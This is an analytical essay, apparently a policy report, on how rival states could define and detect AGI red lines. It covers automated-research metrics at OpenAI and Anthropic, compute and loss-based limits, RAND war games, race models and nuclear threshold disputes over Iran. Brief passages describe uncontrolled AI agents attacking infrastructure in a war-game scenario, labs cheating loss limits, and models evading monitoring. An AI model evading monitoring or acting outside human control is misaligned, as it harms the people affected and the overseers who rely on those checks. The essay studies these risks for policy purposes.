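The first steps of escalation are also less safe than they appear. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as evidence that ambiguity deters. If such ambiguity deters, it should also deter China from a cyberattack on American data centers, one of the milder steps by which China is supposed to communicate its own red line.

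A target's reaction can be just as hard to read. Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that a rival had confirmed its belligerent intentions if it hardened its program against attack while refusing talks and inspections. Mazarr recommends hardening to keep the peace, because it makes attacks less tempting. A government following Mazarr's advice would therefore look aggressive to one following Hendrycks and Khoja's.

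### What precision costs

Making every line exact would not solve the problem either. Altman and Miller study the red lines that states draw against nuclear proliferation, such as those against enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. They ask what weaknesses in each line would let a proliferator advance its program while limiting the punishment. If a line is exact, a rival knows how far it can go, and a determined rival will go that far. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too heavily on finding the right line and too little on Iran's goals.

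Officials often prefer to stay vague about red lines. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote an American envoy's warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort". Such wording leaves the speaker free to decide later how to respond, but Iran could only guess which advances would count as too close.

Ambiguity helps most when the main risk is that a rival will doubt the threat, and when the rival can stay clearly safe without giving up much. It is most harmful when the rival already believes the threat and fears an attack no matter what it does. Either situation could arise under MAIM. Neither government now seems to expect an attack on its AI program, so a vague warning might make both more careful. In a crisis where each side feared that the other was months from superintelligence, the same warning could convince a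 state that it had nothing to gain by stopping.

States therefore don't need to agree on exactly what would trigger an attack, but they do need to agree on some activities that won't. B might promise not to attack any program in which people still choose the experiments, and refuse to say what it would do if people stopped choosing them. A could exploit the promise by automating everything else, so B would have to decide whether it could accept that. A would also have to convince B that its scientists were making the choices, not just approving what the AI proposed.

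## Can anyone tell when AI research has become automated?

A promise to spare any program in which people still choose the experiments works only if a rival can tell who is choosing them. Automated research looks easier to measure than AGI, whose threshold Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls "unknown, potentially unknowable". A laboratory can count the tasks its AI systems finish and compare its progress with earlier years. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such figures in 2026, when AI was doing a large and fast-growing part of their research and people were still directing it. But the two companies measure different things, and outsiders can check very little of what they report.

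### How OpenAI counted tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps, finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

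The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed. For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the published success rates were too high. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

The overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers gave them equal numbers of both tasks, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If researchers then gave them three monitoring jobs for every coding job, it would rise to 65.5 percent, even though no agent had improved. OpenAI warned that changes in what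 researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March. The doubling is good evidence that agents do more useful work alone, but weaker evidence of how much they have improved.

Success on single tasks is a poor guide to success on whole projects. If a project needed four tasks in a row, each with an independent 79 percent chance of success, agents would complete all four unaided 39 percent of the time. If one of the four had a 25 percent chance instead, the overall rate would fall to 12 percent.

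OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

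### The research intern

OpenAI had already announced that it had reached one milestone, an "automated research intern", in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). The company used the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI set this goal in the fall of 2025, chose the deadline, wrote the definition and did the measuring. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so it is unclear whether a system that finished a third of such tasks would qualify. It also allows a lot of human help. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

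Someone who places the danger point at the automation of "significant portions" of research could therefore say that OpenAI has passed it. Someone who places it at an intelligence recursion would disagree, because people still set the company's priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand or stop a project. Even OpenAI's next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, might not count as an intelligence recursion, since the company describes a system that works under human supervision.

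According to a figure from September, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The two can differ because agents might spend days of work on an approach that a good scientist would have quickly rejected.

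OpenAI came closer to measuring who is in charge when it sorted its agents' output by type of work. The categories cover deciding what to work on, designing, building, running and analyzing experiments, and communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. This is some evidence that people still set the direction, but decisions often take few words to state. An agent could choose a laboratory's direction for the next year in one paragraph and then write a million lines of code to carry it out.

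### Share, speed and direction

"Automated" can mean that AI does most of the work, that research goes faster, or that people no longer direct it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses the first meaning by tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. It also tracks how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

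Staff at METR, which tests AI systems, examined Anthropic from inside for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that the company's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

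If Beijing had set its danger point at AI leading half of a laboratory's work, Anthropic had not reached it on these figures. If Beijing had set it at a 50 percent speedup, Anthropic had probably passed it. If Beijing had set it at a doubling of speed, nobody could say whether Anthropic had reached it, because the confidence interval runs from well below a twofold speedup to well above it.

The three measurements can diverge much further than this. Suppose three laboratories each used to need 100 days to produce an improved model, with 30 spent on human work and 70 waiting for experiments to run. AI now does some of the human work in negligible time.

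- In the busy laboratory, AI does 27 of the 30 days' work, and the experiments take as long as before.
- In the frugal laboratory, AI does only 9 days' work, but it helps find a method that cuts the experiments to 14 days.
- In the unattended laboratory, AI does everything and nobody directs it. It chooses experiments badly and needs twice as many.

| Laboratory | Share of human work done by AI | Days per improved model | Speed compared with before | Do people direct the research? |
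|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 90 percent | 73 | 1.4 times | Yes |
| Frugal | 30 percent | 35 | 2.9 times | Yes |
| Unattended | 100 percent | 140 | 0.7 times | No |

Only the unattended laboratory meets the strict definition of automated research, and it improves its models the most slowly. A rival that looked only for laboratories without people would sabotage it and ignore the frugal laboratory, which improves its models four times as fast. A rival that feared loss of control might still be right to worry about the unattended laboratory.

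The busy laboratory illustrates Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part limits the overall speed. Even if AI did all of its human work, the laboratory could never be more than 1.43 times as fast as before, because the experiments would still take 70 days. Anthropic also has a bottleneck. Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, and human review of that code now limits the pace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, likewise argues that a large rise in the amount of code does not mean an equal rise in the pace of research, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree. The Chinese company MiniMax gave the same figure for its own new code in February, but few people would conclude that the two companies were equally close to a recursion.

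Experiments could in principle settle how much AI speeds people up, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) had been comparing software developers' work with and without AI. By February, many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without it, which probably made the estimated speedup too low. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

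### Who decides that a company has crossed a line?

So far, AI companies judge this themselves. In a February 2026 report on its models' risks, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its argument relied heavily on non-public evidence: internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR additional material and answered more than two dozen of its questions.

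METR (2026) found that the original report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, as in the frugal laboratory. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

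A company can therefore be right about its own model for reasons that would not convince anyone else. Similarly, the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic had chosen the right safety level for Opus 4.6, but that its wider process for assigning levels was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

OpenAI acted on another danger before it was sure the danger was real. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments. This was a sensible precaution because the company can lift its restrictions if the evidence turns out to be wrong. A foreign government that sabotages Astra on the same evidence cannot undo the damage. If that government's danger point is a powerful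 cyberweapon, it may also take OpenAI's published account of the episode as a warning.

### Computing power and training loss

A government that cannot see inside a laboratory might monitor its computing power instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would work. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art, and a government monitoring only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them.

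backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, calls this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. A reply points out that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the very strongest may have used more. Computing power has not stopped mattering, and Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But it limits what a laboratory can do better than it reveals what the laboratory has done.

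Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pretraining is the first of two main stages in training a language model. In this stage the model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and gets feedback on the results.

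Loss falls fairly steadily as models improve, so it seems a good candidate for a shared scale, but Kaplan objects that it misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

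Laboratories could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in method. Larsen and colleagues also think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a laboratory could automate its research without crossing the limit.

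Larsen and colleagues raise another problem that affects warning time. A laboratory that respected the limit could keep discovering better training methods and save them up. If it later broke the limit, it might make up the lost ground very quickly. A rival that had measured the laboratory's distance by its loss would have much less time to react than it had expected. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal as part of a broader set of limits. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

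### What a foreign government would see

Public tests do not answer the last of those questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do, but that only evidence from inside a company can show how much they speed up its research. The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

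An analyst abroad might look for a sudden jump instead. Mythos Preview was such a jump, with roughly eight months of ordinary progress in two, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026). Anthropic attributed it to human research but could not make the supporting evidence public. An analyst who studied only that model might have suspected recursive self-improvement. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about one point above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of that paper. That put it less than a month ahead of the trend, so studying it alone would have shown no acceleration.

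Jumps in AI capabilities also have causes other than automated research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) also considers chance, more computing power and better training in agents' skills. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

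A company's most advanced systems may not be public. In October 2026 OpenAI chose to publish mathematical proofs from an internal model, so outsiders could study the proofs. It could have used the same model for AI research and published nothing.

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold identifies two errors an observer could make. A state might miss a breakthrough, for instance because its spies failed to notice a powerful new model design, and learn of it too late to stop its rival. Or it might raise a false alarm. American analysts could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

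Arnold thinks intelligence agencies would have to follow algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data as closely as chips and data centers. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because its makers had needed much less hardware than American companies. But a new algorithm is harder to observe than a data center, which is visible from space, because it may exist only in a few people's heads and a few files. A foreign service would also have a great deal to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites.

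The two errors trade off against each other. Suppose 5 of every 100 laboratories are close to automating their research, and an intelligence agency's method flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It would raise 4 correct alarms and between 9 and 10 false ones, so about 30 percent of its alarms would be right. The state in the earlier worked example, which attacked whenever the chance of danger exceeded 10 percent, would act on every alarm, and about 70 percent of its attacks would hit laboratories that were not close to automating their research. A stricter method might flag 40 percent of the laboratories that are close and only 2 percent of the rest. About half of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 60 percent of the laboratories that are close.

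Restraint can be as hard to detect as progress. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the number of chips working on reinforcement learning for models of that class fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved other models onto the spare chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A foreign intelligence service measuring the electricity going into OpenAI's data centers would have seen almost no change.

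Better access helps, but much doubt remained after METR visited Anthropic in October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were very unsure how to combine it. A Chinese intelligence officer would lack METR's invitation and cooperative host, and would have to consider that the laboratory might be deliberately making itself look slow, a possibility Arnold also raises.

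## What do war games and formal models show about differing definitions?

A government that can't see inside a foreign laboratory has to act on other people's claims about it. RAND, a research institute, has put officials and analysts in that position in a series of exercises about AGI crises. One of these exercises gives the most direct evidence so far that people who define AGI differently give different advice. Researchers have also built mathematical models of the race to AGI, which show that a lot can depend on whether both countries see the race the same way.

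### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise, in which players advise the US president on two pieces of news. First, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

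The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

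As with states A and B in the worked example, the same date can reassure one player and alarm another. A player who thinks of AGI as software for office work may take "12 months" to mean a year to prepare for economic change, while one who thinks of it as an automated laboratory may take it to mean there is almost no time left.

But the players chose their own definitions, so the exercise can't show that the definitions caused their advice. Someone who already distrusted China might prefer a definition that made AGI sound decisive. The recommendations also went beyond sabotage and often included investment and looser energy rules, so the results are better evidence of urgency than of willingness to attack.

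RAND's standard session lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, so six runs would involve only 60 to 96 people. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the institute had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per two-hour session.

### Exercises with a more concrete danger

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise don't need to define AGI to see the danger. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in all four runs argued about who was responsible. They considered the attack an act of war if China was behind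 it, and wanted to preempt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

A disaster like this settles whether the danger has arrived, but too late to prevent it. We also learn little about definitions from comparing the two exercises, because their scenarios differ in almost every other way.

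Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The virus and cyberattack scenarios each concern a particular kind of misuse, so players could respond without agreeing on what AGI is.

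In Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, a single American team responds to events written by the organizers, so there is no Chinese team to misunderstand American statements or make misleading ones. The board game Intelligence Rising has rival teams that play governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. Players evidently find preventive attack tempting, although they face no real consequences for it. "Radically transformative AI" is also broad enough that two players could support the same strike while fearing quite different systems.

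### RAND's framework for preventive attack

In the game, the states that are behind attack, whereas Burdette and Demelash thought a state defending a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. AI that meets this definition need not threaten other countries, because the threat depends on what leaders think it would do to the balance of power.

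A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables, quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The worked example included versions of the first three. The fourth matters because a leader who expects a war anyway sees an attack as a choice of when to fight, so the likely losses do less to discourage it. Governments can influence some of these variables. For instance, sabotage would achieve less against a more resilient AI industry, which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

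The RAND researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. Explosive growth would let one country outproduce the other, and rapid change would leave the weaker country little time to find allies or new defenses. If the gains lasted, it couldn't wait and catch up later. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, which may matter more to a rival than whether a system counts as AGI.

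A definition can imply these expectations. The congressional commission defines AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which sounds as if it would transform an economy and an army, while Zeng Yi describes it as an information-processing tool, which need not transform either.

Import AI points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become, though it seems right, may make them more likely to attack if they believe it. Agreeing on a definition of AGI carries a similar risk, because one that stressed military dominance could make both countries more anxious.

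The monopoly case is unusual because the leading state might not need a definition of AGI. It could set its danger point at "a system as good as ours". But its rival, which has never seen that system, couldn't tell how close it was to that point.

The framework is a reasoned judgment based on three scenarios, and it can't be checked against history because no state has yet gone to war over AGI. Planners can use it to decide what to ask about a rival's leaders, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

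### A game in which sabotage always pays

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, even though both countries would be better off cooperating and mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth.

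In an illustrative example (the numbers are not Root's), each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A country therefore does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the rival sabotages.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

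In the first game, each country would sabotage the other however far from AGI its rival claimed to be, so their definitions of AGI would make no difference. Definitions matter once a breakthrough can change the payoffs. A standard game of this kind has one table of payoffs, known to both players, so a wonder weapon changes the game for both at once. Real governments might disagree about whether a new sensor for finding submarines was a wonder weapon. They would then be playing different games and could easily misread each other's moves.

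### What if the players see AGI differently?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explicitly assume that their two countries share the same perceptions. Each country chooses either to develop AGI at an ordinary pace or to race, which means putting less effort into safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country races, the slower one still has a chance x of winning. If either races, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

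Racing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, so the left side is 20. The table shows what a country can expect at two values of c.

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 60 | 60 |
| Race | Slow | 70 | 50 |
| Slow | Race | 30 | 10 |
| Race | Race | 50 | 30 |

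If the cost is 10, both countries race. If it is 30, each prefers to go slowly if the other does and to race if the other races.

Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model, but the same table shows how those differences could lead both countries to race. Suppose one country thinks of AGI as a useful tool and puts the cost at 10, while the other thinks of a system that could escape human control and puts it at 30. The first country races whatever the second does. The second expects this and races too, because racing gives it a payoff of 30 instead of 10, though it would have preferred both to go slowly.

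A misunderstanding can have the same effect. Suppose both countries privately put the cost at 30, but one hears the other call AGI a tool and starts to doubt that its rival sees the danger. The doubtful country does better by going slowly only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also go slowly. If it is 60 percent sure, it races, and the two countries lose an agreement they both wanted.

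Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, both will go slowly as long as

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is what each country earns in a round when both go slowly, and F is what a country earns by racing alone. Suppose c is 10 again and C is 5 more than F. A country that uses "AGI" to mean a distant stage might see a 10 percent chance that it will arrive in any given round. The left side is then about 1.1, so the country goes slowly. A country that uses "AGI" to mean an earlier stage might put the chance at 50 percent, which makes the left side 10, so it races. The two countries could make these different choices even if they agreed completely about the current state of the technology.

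Something similar happened in Two Moonshots, where a player's definition of AGI affected how much time there seemed to be, and therefore their advice. The example slightly overstates the effect, because an earlier, weaker AGI would probably also be worth less to the winner.

The models also disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a high enough cost makes it possible for both countries to go slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that AGI gives its first owner total dominance, and finds that the expected damage has no effect on when a country deploys it. A country that waits faces the same danger if its rival goes ahead, so it gains no safety by waiting. For a nuclear first strike, by contrast, the smallest gain that would justify an attack is

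V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here, I is the cost of striking, π is the chance of disarming the enemy, and D is the damage if the strike fails. If I is 10 and π is 50 percent, raising D from 100 to 200 raises V* from 120 to 220.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines the costs at which racing or pausing would serve a state's own interest. Its model includes uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence, and about which state is better placed to do so. This is different from uncertainty about what the other state means by "superintelligence".

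### An exercise that would test the definition

RAND could turn Two Moonshots into an experiment by randomly assigning players to three groups whose briefings differ only in the sentence defining AGI. Every briefing would give the same account of what Chinese systems can do and report that China expects to reach AGI within 12 months. One group's briefing would define AGI as AI that does AI research without people, and another's would define it as AI that does most office work as well as a typical employee. The third group would get no definition and would write down its own.

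Before any discussion, each player would privately record how long the United States could safely wait and the most forceful step it should take, from talks to cyber sabotage to a military strike. Once discussion starts, players influence one another, so 13 answers from one room are no longer independent evidence.

If players gave different advice under the two assigned definitions, negotiators would have good reason to work on definitions. If the advice did not differ, but advice in the third group still varied with the definitions players had chosen, those choices would probably reflect attitudes the players already held.

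The experiment would be feasible. If 20 percent of players would recommend sabotage under one definition and 40 percent under the other, the organizers would need about 80 players per definition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take roughly a dozen sessions of the usual size, plus about six for the third group. RAND ran ten sessions for Viral Uplift.

In a second round, players could learn that Chinese officials had been using a different definition from the start. The organizers would then ask the players whether they thought the officials had lied and whether they would believe the next statement. A more ambitious version would put American and Chinese teams in separate rooms and have them exchange statements, in both languages, about how far each side is from AGI. Half of the pairs would share a definition, and the other half would unknowingly use different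 ones. Serving Chinese officials might well decline to take part, but using scholars and retired officers would still be better than scripting China's part.

AI players could help the organizers choose the wording. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that they make it possible to run a game hundreds of times in hours and to control precisely what each player knows. But AI models may react to the word "AGI" very differently from a general. A discussion of human players, also in War on the Rocks, stresses the debriefing, when players can explain how and why they reached their decisions. In this experiment, the organizers could use the debriefing to ask whether players had relied on the definition in their briefing or gone back to their own.

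## What do nuclear disputes over thresholds show?

War games can suggest how officials might react to an unclear threshold, but governments have been arguing over real ones since the 1970s. Three nuclear disputes each mostly involve one kind of disagreement. Israel and the United States placed the threshold for Iran's nuclear program at different stages. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974 to limit nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued about how to measure the tests' yields. The test ban treaty that negotiators finished in 1996 prohibits every "nuclear explosion" but does not define the term.

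### Two red lines for Iran

To make uranium usable in a bomb, a country enriches it, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors usually need less than 5 percent, and weapons about 90 percent. The early stages take the most work, so a country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

In *The Red Line*, his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu wanted the line drawn before Iran finished the medium stage of uranium enrichment. He thought the relevant question was "at what stage can we no longer stop Iran", rather than when Iran would get the bomb. He said Iran needed thousands of centrifuges in very large plants to enrich the uranium, and Israel could see and bomb those plants. But Iran could make the detonator in under a year, in a workshop the size of a classroom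 that others might never find.

President Obama had set a later line that March, telling a pro-Israel lobbying group that his policy was to prevent Iran "from obtaining a nuclear weapon" (*President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference*). In January his defense secretary, Leon Panetta, had said that Iran was not trying to develop one, according to CIPS's *Enrichment or Weapons*, a Canadian commentary. The administration still needed an observable sign to watch for. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank, judged that this was probably enrichment to 90 percent, and that by drawing the line there the administration had signaled that it would tolerate many sensitive activities short of a weapon.

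Israel and the United States drew different red lines for Iran's nuclear program partly because their air forces had different capabilities. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, spoke of a "zone of immunity", the stage at which Israel could no longer seriously damage the program. The Algemeiner's *Keeping U.S. and Israeli Red Lines Pink on Iran* explains that Israel would reach this point sooner than the United States, whose more powerful military options let it wait longer. Israel therefore needed more warning time, and would have needed it even if both governments had feared the same thing.

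### One inspection report, two readings

Both governments could read the same figures. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants at least once a month, and the agency published its findings every quarter. Netanyahu stressed that his speech relied on these public reports. The table gives four findings from August 2013, as summarized in *The August IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport and Kimball, 2013). The table's readings of these findings are inferences from each government's stated line.

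| Finding | Read against Israel's line | Read against Obama's line |
|---|---|---|
| Iran holds 185.8 kg of 20 percent uranium gas | About three-quarters of the 240 to 250 kg needed for one bomb | Iran has no weapons-grade uranium |
| It has turned, or is about to turn, another 185 kg into solid oxide | Iran could turn it back into gas | The oxide is reactor fuel unless Iran turns it back |
| It has installed 1,008 advanced centrifuges but is not running them | Iran could soon enrich faster | Spare capacity is not a weapon |
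| Talks about suspected past weapons research are stuck | This matters less than the uranium | This matters most, because it bears on whether Iran wants a bomb |

The second finding is that a state can stay under a limit while keeping material that could take it over. Iran had produced 372 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium, well over the limit, but stayed under it by converting about half to oxide. Davenport and Kimball report estimates that Iran could reverse the conversion in as little as one to two weeks, losing perhaps 60 percent of the material. Even then, 185 kilograms of oxide would yield 74 kilograms of gas and bring the stock to about 260 kilograms, above the limit. They add that inspectors would probably have noticed, because Iran would have had to move the material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* estimates that reconversion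 would take months, but also concludes that the oxide could supply a weapon.

The Carnegie Endowment (2013) points out that the inspectors' figures don't show how likely Iran was to rush to build a bomb. Independent experts mostly agreed on what Iran's centrifuges could do, but differed over what counted as "breakout", usually defined as the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Some treated having enough 20 percent enriched uranium for one bomb as the critical stage. Most others, and Western intelligence agencies, pointed out that Iran would still have to enrich it further, turn it into metal and design a warhead, which would take many months.

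Iran's assurances had the same problem. In August 2012 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, declared that Iran had never sought nuclear weapons and would never give up its right to peaceful nuclear energy (The Iran Primer's *Khamenei on Nuclear Weapons*). If Obama believed that Iran had never sought weapons, then Iran was far from his line, and its insistence on nuclear energy gave him little reason to worry. Netanyahu could have believed the whole statement and still been alarmed, because it meant Iran would keep its centrifuges.

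Even so, Iran stayed below Israel's line. The Iran Times noted that Iran kept sending uranium to be made into fuel for a research reactor that already had plenty, without explaining why. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment told Ynet, an Israeli news site, that Iran did not want to provoke an attack. This is decent evidence that a clear line can influence a rival, although Iran was also under heavy sanctions and preparing for talks. The case also shows that a state facing two different red lines can satisfy both by staying behind the earlier one, if it can accept that limit.

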